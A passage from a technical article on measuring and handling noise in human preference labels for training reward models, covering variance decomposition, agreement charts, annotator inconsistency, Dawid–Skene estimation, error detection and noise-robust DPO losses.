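| 3 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 3 |

This is a crossed design, because every annotator rates every answer. Analysis of variance reduces the table to four mean squares: 17.33 for answers ($MS_I$), 16 for annotators ($MS_A$), 1.33 for the annotators' different reactions to particular answers ($MS_{IA}$), and 1 for repeats ($MS_R$). With $n$ = 4 answers, $m$ = 2 annotators and $r$ = 2 ratings each, the variances are:

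$$\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}} = MS_R, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{MS_{IA}-MS_R}{r}$$

$$\sigma^2_{\text{annotator}} = \frac{MS_A-MS_{IA}}{nr}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{answer}} = \frac{MS_I-MS_{IA}}{mr}$$

These come to 1, 0.17, 1.83 and 4. Reproducibility is the sum of the two middle terms, 2. The answers account for 57% of the total variance of 7, differences between people for 29%, and inconsistency within a person for 14%.

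Nearly all of the difference between the annotators comes from Y scoring two points lower, so showing both of them examples of each score would help more than telling them to concentrate. If the developer only needs to rank the answers, this difference doesn't matter. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses separate reliability measures for exact scores and rankings. In this example, absolute agreement is 4/7, or 0.57, while consistency, which ignores differences in the annotators' averages, is 4/5.17, or 0.77. A real study would need more than two annotators, because two people provide very little information about how much people in general differ.

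Ordinary agreement statistics can't separate the causes of disagreement. They compare two sources under one condition at a time, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) notes.

In a much larger crossed study, *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight AI systems captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Of the variance attributed to random factors, 29% came from differences in the annotators' average scores and 23% from their different reactions to particular sentences. Differences between the AI systems, which the ratings were meant to measure, accounted for only 0.7% of the total variation. No annotator rated the same item twice, so the 33% left as residual could be inconsistency or taste.

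Rating more sentences wouldn't have produced a reliable ranking, because the annotators disagreed about which systems were better. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 annotators. Even 27 may be too few, because the differences between the systems' average scores were small enough that they could have arisen by chance from three people's conflicting tastes.

### What changes for binary choices

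When the interface shuffles the two answers, an annotator can't be generally harsh or lenient, so that part of reproducibility disappears. Repeatability then depends on the pair as well as the annotator. The same careful person might choose A half the time on a close pair and 90% of the time on another, and would contradict themselves far more often on the close pair.

The variation can still be split, using mismatches instead of mean squares. Let $B$ be the share of pairs on which two different annotators disagree, and $W$ the share on which one annotator contradicts an earlier label. If each answer wins half the time and people don't remember their earlier labels, the total variance is ¼, and its parts are:

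$$\text{repeatability} = \frac{W}{2}, \qquad \text{reproducibility} = \frac{B-W}{2}, \qquad \text{items} = \frac{1}{4} - \frac{B}{2}$$

With an agreement rate of 75% and self-consistency of 86%, $B$ is 0.25 and $W$ is 0.14. Items then account for 50% of the variance, repeatability for 28% and reproducibility for 22%. More than half of the disagreement between people (0.14 out of 0.25) can be explained by people's inconsistency with themselves.

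### When agreement falls after a model update

Suppose a developer switches to answers from a newer model in week seven. In the same week, the vendor adds five annotators to a team of 20 and rewrites part of the guidelines. Agreement on the batch's 200 double-labelled pairs, 50 from each of four tasks, falls from its usual 75% to 64%, below the chart's lower limit.

| Task | Disagreements in a usual week | Disagreements in week seven | Increase |
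|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 17 | 19 | 2 |
| Advice | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| Factual questions | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Coding | 8 | 17 | 9 |

Disagreement increased most on coding and factual questions. Creative writing has the most disagreements in a simple Pareto count, but people normally disagree about creative writing. Perhaps the old model often made mistakes on coding and factual questions, which made the better response easy to pick, and the new model makes fewer. But the increase might also come from new annotators who can't read code or check facts.

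If all 25 annotators share the work equally, about 37% of pairs will include at least one of the five new annotators. Even if those five clicked at random, the expected agreement rate would be about 66%. They could therefore explain the whole fall in agreement only if their labels were close to random, and a few easy gold questions would reveal that.

The most informative test is to rescore old work, as exam boards do, by mixing 200 pairs from before the update into the next batch. If the current team still agrees on 75% of the old pairs, the new answers are the likely cause. If agreement on them has dropped too, something about the people, guidelines or interface has changed. With 200 old pairs and 200 new ones, a gap between 75% and 64% is about 2.4 standard errors, so one week of data would give fairly strong evidence.

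The team can test the guidelines at the same time by having randomly chosen pairs of annotators use the old version. Annotators would then label half of the old answer pairs and half of the new ones under each version, and the team could use all 400 answer pairs both to compare the guidelines and to compare the answers.

| Cause | Agreement on old pairs | Self-consistency | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
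| Careless work | Falls | Falls | Errors on easy gold questions, often by a few people |
| Ambiguous guideline | Falls only under the new version | May not change | Disagreement on pairs the new wording covers |
| New annotators | Falls where a newcomer took part | Depends on the newcomers | Established annotators still agree with one another |
| AI-written labels | Often rises | Often rises | Choices that closely match a chatbot's |
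| Harder answer pairs | No change | Falls on new pairs | More ties and "slightly better" choices from everyone |

If harder pairs are the cause, the annotators don't need retraining. The team should recalculate the limits or use a chart that adjusts for difficulty.

### How large each effect can be

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides evidence that a change of model can produce pairs that are harder to judge. It compared each model's answers with and without access to the user's stored memories. Participants rated the two answers "about the same" in 10% of cases when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written both and in 21% when GPT-5.2 had. The instructions were the same, so the choice of model alone may double the share of these ratings.

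Close calls also account for much of the disagreement in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026). Six people judged 120 answer pairs, and the study left out one who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the differing verdicts among the remaining five, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both people picked a side, they agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.68. A project that doesn't allow ties would make the choice nearly random in many of these cases.

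*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) treats disagreement as a measure of difficulty. All five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of items, and an AI judge matched the most common human label more often when the humans agreed with one another. The judge's results support this measure less than they seem to, because a label that barely won the vote is harder to match even if the item isn't difficult.

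The best figure on how guidelines affect agreement comes from exam scoring. The Center for Assessment describes a 2014 study in which the top score originally required a "thorough and accurate explanation" with details that "clearly support the argument". Under the revised rubric, answers had to include the required concept and two supporting details. The largest gain in rater agreement from changes of this kind was 30%.

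There is less evidence about newcomers. Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees blamed limited onboarding for inconsistent labels but gave no measurements. In the long-term study of Mechanical Turk described earlier, workers' accuracy changed little with experience, which suggests that who joins may matter more than how recently they joined. *Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023) reviews studies of differences between annotators. In one, people whose first language wasn't English labelled fewer tweets as hateful than native speakers did. In another, experts and laypeople who coded occupations agreed with each other about as well as the experts agreed among themselves.

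Careless work is hard to measure on its own. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of its 972 judgments (16%) for incomplete answer pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour, but not all of those judgments were necessarily careless.

AI-written labels can raise agreement. In *TaP*, AI annotators agreed with one another on more than 90% of preference samples, compared with nearly 80% for humans. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) replaced an AI annotator with a second human, and kappa on a yes-or-no label fell from 0.76 to 0.68. If some annotators in our example had started consulting a chatbot in week seven, human agreement could have fallen further than the chart shows.

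For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about AI use by crowdworkers. Of 100 who had collected free-text answers, 44 had seen AI-written ones. The most common warning signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. The paper also cites an earlier study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using AI for open-ended questions. A choice between A and B contains no writing to check, so researchers collecting preferences have even less evidence of AI use unless they ask for written reasons.

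### Answers without preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a deeper cause than any of these is that annotators often have no settled preference to report. They divide responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but has to complete the task. The idea comes from Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artifact results from a misread item or a misunderstood scale. A genuine preference reflects the person's real values or tastes, though it may be weakly formed.

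Ghafouri and colleagues would handle each type differently. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences, and respond to artifacts by fixing the task or screening annotators. Genuine preferences can go into training.

They first looked for these types in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which one person gave identical answers from the same model scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

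| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

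These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the analysis covered only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends on interpretation. The researchers considered the type of content when classifying each case, so it isn't surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk were classified as non-attitudes. PRISM showed people several models' replies to their opening message at once, so a polite greeting may have scored lower beside a better one.

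The second dataset was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs of similar prompts. In three of the pairs, both prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words, yet an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful, and people scored it clearly lower than the milder prompt 8% of the time.

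Across all seven pairs, the paper counts 240 of 673 comparisons, or 36%, as inconsistent because the scores were at least 15 points apart. But in four of the pairs, the two prompts deserved different scores. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, annotators correctly scored the more harmful prompt clearly higher about 106 times, which seems to account for over 40% of the reported inconsistencies.

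### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would happen if a developer filtered out the least consistent annotators. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and theme:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same number of their scores chosen at random}}$$

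The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The effect appears smaller in the appendix, which describes simulated panels of five annotators with a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half did so on 11. The two counts add up to almost 19% of prompts, so the headline figure seems to combine both comparisons. Filtering out the inconsistent half would change only about one verdict in nine.

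A high ratio may also reflect good judgment. Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from benign to harmful, so an annotator who scores every prompt by its severity could vary about as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. That gives a ratio near 1, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Someone who gives 90 to every prompt about children and 30 to every prompt about privacy would have a ratio of 0 and look perfectly consistent. Removing high-ratio annotators could therefore remove some of the most discerning ones, along with the more permissive views they tend to hold.

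The examples of identical or reworded items remain good evidence that some ratings don't reflect a stable view. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting annotators by these measures would improve a reward model.

### When disagreement is information

Li and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the same data, treating disagreement as a sign of how people with different values see harm and objecting to averaging it away. Annotators who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower ones. Disagreement was greatest for prompts of intermediate to high harm. AI models also predicted people's ratings better when adapted to the individual. If a developer discarded the contested prompts, the reward model would learn nothing about the cases where users most need it to recognise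 more than one reasonable answer.

Only some of the disagreement among annotators can be shown to come from their values. Annotators' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. Much of the rest could reflect personal values that the questionnaires missed, or it could be noise. Each person rated each prompt only once, so the data can't separate the two.

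When two annotators disagree about a pair, the team can show it to both again a few days later to separate stable differences from noise. If both repeat their choices, they probably have a real difference of opinion or read the instructions differently, and asking for their reasons should show which. If either changes sides, the original disagreement may have been due to chance. In the earlier calculation, reproducibility measures the stable differences and repeatability measures the noise. A developer might keep both labels if the difference is stable and collect more if it looks like noise. Treating every disagreement as a defect would teach annotators to guess what the majority will say.

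### Consistently measuring the wrong thing

Repeating items can't show whether an annotator who answers consistently is applying the criterion the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer also wanted emotional support. Such an annotator would pass every consistency check. To find these cases, they suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria and testing whether particular items work differently for different groups.

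A team can even create the problem while responding to a signal. Suppose annotators in the week-seven example are unsure about 40% of the pairs and agree on half of those by chance. A supervisor tells them to choose the longer answer whenever they are unsure. They now agree on all of those pairs, which raises the agreement rate from 64% to 84%, just inside the chart's upper limit. Self-consistency also rises, so the process looks better than it did before the update, but the reward model learns to prefer long answers.

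Sadab and Sakhawat found a bias of this kind in their emoji ratings. The average number of emojis a system produced explained 79% of the differences between the systems' scores. One annotator's ranking of the systems followed output length almost perfectly, while another's slightly favoured shorter outputs. When Sadab and Sakhawat removed the effect by comparing only outputs with the same number of emojis for the same sentence, the system that had ranked sixth of eight came first.

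## Label-noise methods compared with process control

Finding the cause of a fall in quality doesn't repair the labels a team has already collected. If carelessness had caused the fall in week seven, the developer would still have 5,000 preference pairs with an unknown number of bad labels. Label-noise methods are meant to make such a dataset usable by estimating the right labels, picking out the doubtful ones, or training a model in a way that allows for errors. They also work on datasets whose annotators left years ago, when it is too late for a control chart to prompt a repair.

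### Estimating labels and accuracy together

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the correct labels and each annotator's error rates together. The two are linked, since one could count an annotator's errors given the correct labels, and work out which labels to trust given the error rates. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a workhorse of crowdsourcing and says its original purpose was to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers.

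The method alternates between estimating each annotator's accuracy from the current best guess at the labels and updating that guess using those accuracies.

| Pair | X | Y | Z | Share of votes for A | Probability of A after one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 3 | B | B | B | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 4 | B | B | A | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 5 | A | B | B | 0.33 | 0.26 |

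The vote shares serve as the first guess. X's labels have probabilities of 1, 0.67, 1, 0.67 and 0.33, so X's estimated accuracy is their average, 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.80 for Y and 0.67 for Z. If $\theta_m$ is annotator $m$'s accuracy and both answers are equally likely to be right beforehand, the odds that A is right are:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \prod_{m\text{ chose }A}\frac{\theta_m}{1-\theta_m}\;\prod_{m\text{ chose }B}\frac{1-\theta_m}{\theta_m}$$

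On pair 2, this gives 2.75 × 4 × 0.5 = 5.5, or a probability of 0.85. Pair 5 also had a two-to-one vote, but its majority answer has a probability of only 0.74 because that majority includes Z, the least accurate annotator. The new probabilities change the accuracies to 0.77, 0.87 and 0.59, and the method repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. With enough data, it can overrule a majority, since one annotator with 95% accuracy outweighs two with 70% by odds of 19 to 5.4.

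The full model gives each annotator a separate error rate for every way of confusing one label with another. This often overfits small datasets, according to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014). One error rate per annotator is usually enough for preference pairs with shuffled answers. An extension called GLAD also lets accuracy depend on the item. In the version in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), an annotator with ability $\alpha$ is right about an item with easiness $\beta$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when the easiness is 1 and 60% when it is 0.2.

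*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the assumptions that annotators behave the same way throughout and that their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. The first assumption conflicts directly with the purpose of a control chart. If an annotator is right 90% of the time for three weeks and 60% of the time for the next three, the model would put their accuracy near 75%, giving the early labels too little weight and the late ones too much. The method also assumes that a right label exists, so someone with unusual but sincere tastes looks inaccurate.

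### Ordinary users as annotators

*Users as Annotators* applies a similar method to people who never agreed to be careful. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user wrote the prompt and is well placed to judge, but may click at random, and the platform can't plant gold questions or repeats in a conversation it doesn't control. The study's solution is to take the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. A user then chooses the stronger model's answer with probability:

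$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is how often fully attentive users prefer the stronger model, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, which works like the commitment level. If $\mu$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user with $\eta$ = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. After 50 choices, this 19-point difference is about three standard errors.

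The choices alone can't separate $\mu$ from $\eta$. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu$ = 0.6 or mostly clicking at random with $\mu$ = 1. The study suggests having engineers or language experts label a few tens of samples to estimate $\mu$. The estimate would be rough, but an error in $\mu$ wouldn't change the ranking of users who had each labelled the same number of pairs.

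The experiments used 400 simulated users with 50 choices each, and a reward model stood in for a careful person. Keeping the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version by one to six points in all four main tests. When both answers came from the same model, $\mu$ was 0.5 and the win rate was 59% with or without filtering, although a filter that knew each user's true attentiveness would have reached 67%. Real users may be harder to classify, since someone with good reasons to prefer the weaker model's answers would look inattentive.

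### Ranking suspect labels

Error detection methods look for individual labels that look wrong. Confident learning, a widely used method that Northcutt and colleagues developed, trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, so the model that checks a label was not trained on it. For each type of label, the method then averages the predicted probability of that label over the items that carry it, and uses this average as a threshold. If items labelled B have an average predicted probability of 0.72 for B, the threshold for B is 0.72. An item labelled A with a predicted probability of 0.85 for B exceeds this threshold, so the method counts its label as a likely error.

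This method works well for photographs of cats and dogs, but less well for preferences. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 85% of careful people would choose B on each of 1,000 pairs. About 150 careful labels would still favour A, and the method would flag all of them.

A model can also learn to predict errors directly. Apple's *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2024) does this for search relevance judgments in three applications, including music and video streaming. Training such a model normally requires past labels already marked as right or wrong, which preference projects seldom have.

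For preferences, the usual substitute is the reward gap, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. A negative gap suggests a mistaken label. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, including several based on this idea. Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets, trained a language model on each version with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and scored the results with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The next table gives the average scores for one method, in which a majority vote of six public reward models decided whether each label was unreliable.

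| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the suspect pairs helped every time, while flipping their labels did harm on three of four datasets. Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 to find out why. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Neither answer to such a prompt could be very good, so swapping the labels didn't help, and some of the labels had been right already. If someone had read those 50 pairs during collection, the team could have fixed the source of the prompts instead of paying for labels it would later discard.

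The benchmark can't measure how many real errors each method found, because nobody knows the right labels, as Yeh and Li acknowledge. Reward models also scored the outcome, so a bias they all share would look like an improvement. How much data to remove remains guesswork. Yeh and Li put the best share at 20% to 30%, but in their tests of the reward-gap method on Anthropic-HH, the score went from 6.14 to 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06 as the share removed rose from 10% to 40%, which looks more like noise than a peak.

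### Why suspects can't give an error rate

Klie and colleagues recommend random sampling for estimating an error rate, even when automatic detection is available, because the labels a detector flags are a biased sample. Suppose 500 of 5,000 labels, or 10%, are wrong. A detector flags the 500 most suspicious labels, and reviewers find that 200 of them are wrong. The 40% error rate among the flagged labels greatly overstates the true rate, since they were selected as likely errors. Dividing the 200 errors by all 5,000 labels gives 4%, which is too low because it misses the 300 errors among the labels nobody checked.

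Auditing a random sample of the other 4,500 labels solves the problem. If reviewers check 200 of these and find 13 errors, they can estimate about 290 errors in that group and 490 in total, or 9.8% of all labels. The exact 95% interval for that rate runs from about 7% to 14%, so a team that wants a more precise figure needs a larger audit.

The number of pairs a label-noise detector flags is a poor measure to put on a control chart. A rule that removes the 20% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps will remove 20% of a batch even if every label is correct. The error rate in a small random audit is a better measure to chart, and reviewers can spend the rest of their time on the pairs the detector flags.

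### Losses that expect errors

Noise-tolerant training keeps the dataset as it is and changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Let $h$ be the score of the answer labelled as better minus the score of the other one. The ordinary preference loss is $L(h) = -\log\sigma(h)$. Suppose each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of having been flipped. The label-smoothed loss, known in this setting as conservative DPO, mixes in some of the loss for the opposite label:

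$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(h) + \varepsilon\,L(-h)$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, showed that this doesn't remove the effect of the flips. Their unbiased loss subtracts the opposite term and rescales the result:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(h) - \varepsilon\,L(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The unbiased loss, averaged over random flips, equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. If two answers' true scores differ by one point, 73% of careful labels favour the better one. Flipping one label in ten at random lowers that share to 68.5%. With unlimited data, training on the flipped labels would produce a gap of 0.78 points under the ordinary loss, 0.61 under the label-smoothed loss, and the true gap of 1 under the unbiased loss. Label smoothing therefore makes a model's predictions less confident but does not undo the noise.

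The correction gives each label more influence, so a single wrong label does more damage, although the updates are correct on average. In the first example of a reward model, a label for A had a weight of 0.27 and a label for B a weight of 0.73. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the unbiased loss adds 0.125 to both. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that training needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data to reach the same quality as with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as much for a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as much for 40%.

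The developer also has to choose $\varepsilon$. If the true flip rate is 10% but the developer sets it to 20%, the learned gap in the example overshoots to 1.44. On very clear pairs, training would keep widening the gap without limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. Published rates of disagreement with experts are often higher, but they aren't flip rates, because careful people also disagree about close calls and the Bradley–Terry formula already accounts for that. Chowdhury and colleagues tune $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation. Gold questions can be used to estimate it more directly. If annotators correctly answer 90% of gold questions that every careful person would get right, the flip rate is about 10%, provided that annotators are no more careful on these questions than elsewhere.

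Some losses don't need a value for $\varepsilon$ at all. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which $\ell(h) + \ell(-h)$ is always the same constant, $K$. Random flips then change the average loss to:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-h) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) + \varepsilon K$$

This is the clean loss, scaled down and shifted, so the same model minimises both. Nishimori and colleagues extend the proof to cases where labels flip more often in one direction than the other. Their example is an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. But the flip rates in the proof depend only on whether the better answer comes first or second. If the interface shuffles the answers, this annotator's errors depend on what the answers contain, so the proof doesn't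 cover them.

### Experiments with random noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler ran the best-known early test in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). They had a small language model write answers for summarisation and dialogue tasks, treated a larger reward model's labels as correct, and corrupted between 5% and 50% of them before training with DPO. Each ten-point increase in noise lowered the win rate against the untrained model by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, training improved the model on balance.

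Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise: random flips, errors concentrated on close calls, and random errors in the scores that determine the labels. At the same error rate, all three did similar damage. Removing pairs with similar scores helped against the second and third kinds, even when it discarded over half of the data, but it didn't help against random flips, which are just as common on clear pairs. The filter used scores from the reward model that defined the correct labels, which no real project would have.

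In a harder test of their unbiased loss, Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a film-review task. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 with the unbiased loss, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. Ordinary DPO on clean labels also scored 0.99. The recovery is impressive, but the flips were exactly the kind the loss is designed to correct, and the task was so easy that training on clean labels nearly reached the maximum score.

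Results on real preference data are less favourable. When Yeh and Li trained on their four datasets without cleaning them, the unbiased loss scored below ordinary DPO on all four, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic-HH. Removing suspect pairs before training raised its scores, but not enough to match ordinary DPO on the uncleaned data. A poorly chosen $\varepsilon$ could explain some of this. The errors in these datasets may also not resemble random flips.

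A more recent experiment suggests that moderate random noise may not need a special loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 after replacing some ratings with random ones. With a quarter of the labels corrupted, performance on two benchmarks stayed close to its original level. It dropped least on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult chat questions. This fits the theoretical finding in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) that noise does less damage when good and bad answers are easy to tell apart. A systematic shift in how people used the rating scale also did little harm, but such a shift doesn't favour one sort of answer over another.

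### Coin flips on a fifth of the pairs

Suppose a vendor delivers 5,000 pairs a week for six weeks, and from the first day its annotators label 20% of them at random. About half of those random labels match what a careful annotator would have chosen, so about 10% of all labels differ from the careful annotator's choice.

A developer who discovers this afterwards can train with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1. This makes the loss correct on average, but by the formula for data requirements, the 30,000 labels are only as informative as about 19,200 clean ones. Dawid–Skene could help if each pair had three or more labels, but only 200 pairs a week have even a second label, so most of the dataset has no labels to compare.

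Suppose the vendor has an agreement chart from earlier projects, with the usual baseline of 75%. Two annotators are both careful on 64% of pairs and match by chance on half of the rest, so agreement falls to 0.64 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.66. This is almost exactly the lower limit for 200 double-labelled pairs, so each batch has about a 47% chance of signalling, and the chart takes two weeks on average to signal.

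If the vendor then finds and removes the cause, perhaps a new target for pairs per hour, the last four weeks are clean. The dataset is then equivalent to about 26,400 clean labels, a gain of 7,200 that requires 1,200 second labels and an investigation. This is the optimistic case, since the investigation may find nothing or the contract may end before the chart signals.

The two approaches also work together. After the repair, $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 is right for the first two weeks and too high for the rest. To set $\varepsilon$ separately for each period, a developer needs a record of when the problem started and stopped, which the vendor's chart and log of changes would supply.

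### The same number of errors, all in one direction

A shared habit can produce the same error rate as the coin flips. On 20% of the pairs, perhaps those with long technical answers, every annotator might pick the longer answer without reading closely. If the longer answer is better half the time, 10% of all labels are wrong.

Like the supervisor's rule in the week-seven example, always picking the longer answer raises agreement, in this case to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.80. A three-sigma chart would signal in only about one batch in 15, and a CUSUM would take about five weeks to signal. If the habit already existed during the baseline period, neither chart would detect it.

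Dawid–Skene becomes more confident in the wrong answers. If three annotators with estimated accuracies of 80% all choose the longer answer, the model gives it a probability of 98.5%. Suppose a fourth annotator with the same estimated accuracy reads both answers and chooses the shorter one. The probability is still 94%, and the model lowers its estimate of the careful annotator's accuracy. The assumption of independent errors has failed. If two annotators have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, they make the same error on a share of items equal to:

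$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two annotators each have an error rate of 10%, both are wrong on 1% of items when their errors are independent and on 10% when their errors coincide completely. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study AI judges, and part of its result probably applies to people. In one set of tests, pairing judges from different model families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Hiring annotators from a second vendor might likewise help less than expected.

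Adding more annotators doesn't solve the problem either. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that averaging 12 evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 removes only as much bias as averaging 1.1 independent ones. The random noise in the average falls to 29% of one evaluator's, so the panel looks more certain but is almost as biased. In *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of AI-simulated users, 58% of the variance in errors was common to all simulators, and adding the same offset to every simulator left their disagreement unchanged.

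The unbiased loss can make the problem worse. Its $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 matches the average flip rate, but the actual rate is 100% on the affected pairs where the shorter answer is better, and zero everywhere else. The loss increases the push from every label, including the biased ones. When the reward model scores both answers equally, the push towards the longer answer is 25% stronger than with the ordinary loss.

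An error detector trained on these labels would learn the same bias towards longer answers, so it would accept the biased labels and flag the few that favour shorter answers. Public reward models can avoid this only if their training data didn't have the same bias.

### What happened with length-biased labels

In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of noise by marking the longer answer as preferred in pairs whose answers differed greatly in length. These pairs made up 30% or 50% of the training data. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 150 prompts with reference answers.

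| Training method | Win rate, 30% biased | Length in tokens | Win rate, 50% biased | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 36% | 407 | 35% | 418 |
| Label-smoothed | 34% | 366 | 29% | 361 |
| Unbiased | 57% | 450 | 58% | 472 |
| Afzali and colleagues' method | 49% | 363 | 46% | 352 |

The unbiased loss produced the longest answers, as the calculation above suggests. It also had the highest win rate, so the experiment doesn't show that it failed overall. GPT-4 may have favored the extra length for the same reason people do, or the loss may have improved the answers in other ways. These explanations are hard to separate without a model trained on unbiased labels for comparison.

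A second test gave a clearer result. Afzali and colleagues flipped labels to favour harmful answers, then scored the trained models for harmfulness. With 5% of labels flipped, the unbiased loss did slightly better than ordinary DPO (3.38 against 3.51). With 15% flipped, it did worse (3.96 against 3.67). Their own method scored 2.94.

That method first trains the model on a small extra dataset in which the bias is very common and each prompt carries a special marker, so the model learns to show the bias when it sees the marker. The main training then penalises answers that resemble this behaviour. The method doesn't require the flip rate, but somebody has to suspect the bias and collect examples of it beforehand.

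A team that suspects a length bias can also check for it directly by charting the share of labels that favour the longer answer. If this is normally 50%, the habit in the example would raise it to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The chart can use all 5,000 weekly labels, so its limits are about 48% and 52%, and it would signal in the first week without any second labels. A signal wouldn't prove bias, because a new model's longer answers may be better. The chart would also miss a bias that was present from the start. To detect that, the team needs outside evidence, such as gold questions on which the shorter answer is right, or pairs in which one answer is a padded copy of the other. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise shows mathematically that AI judges' scores and disagreements can't reveal an error they all share without an external reference or further assumptions.

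### Choosing between them

| Method | When it acts | Data it needs | Main assumption | Output | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
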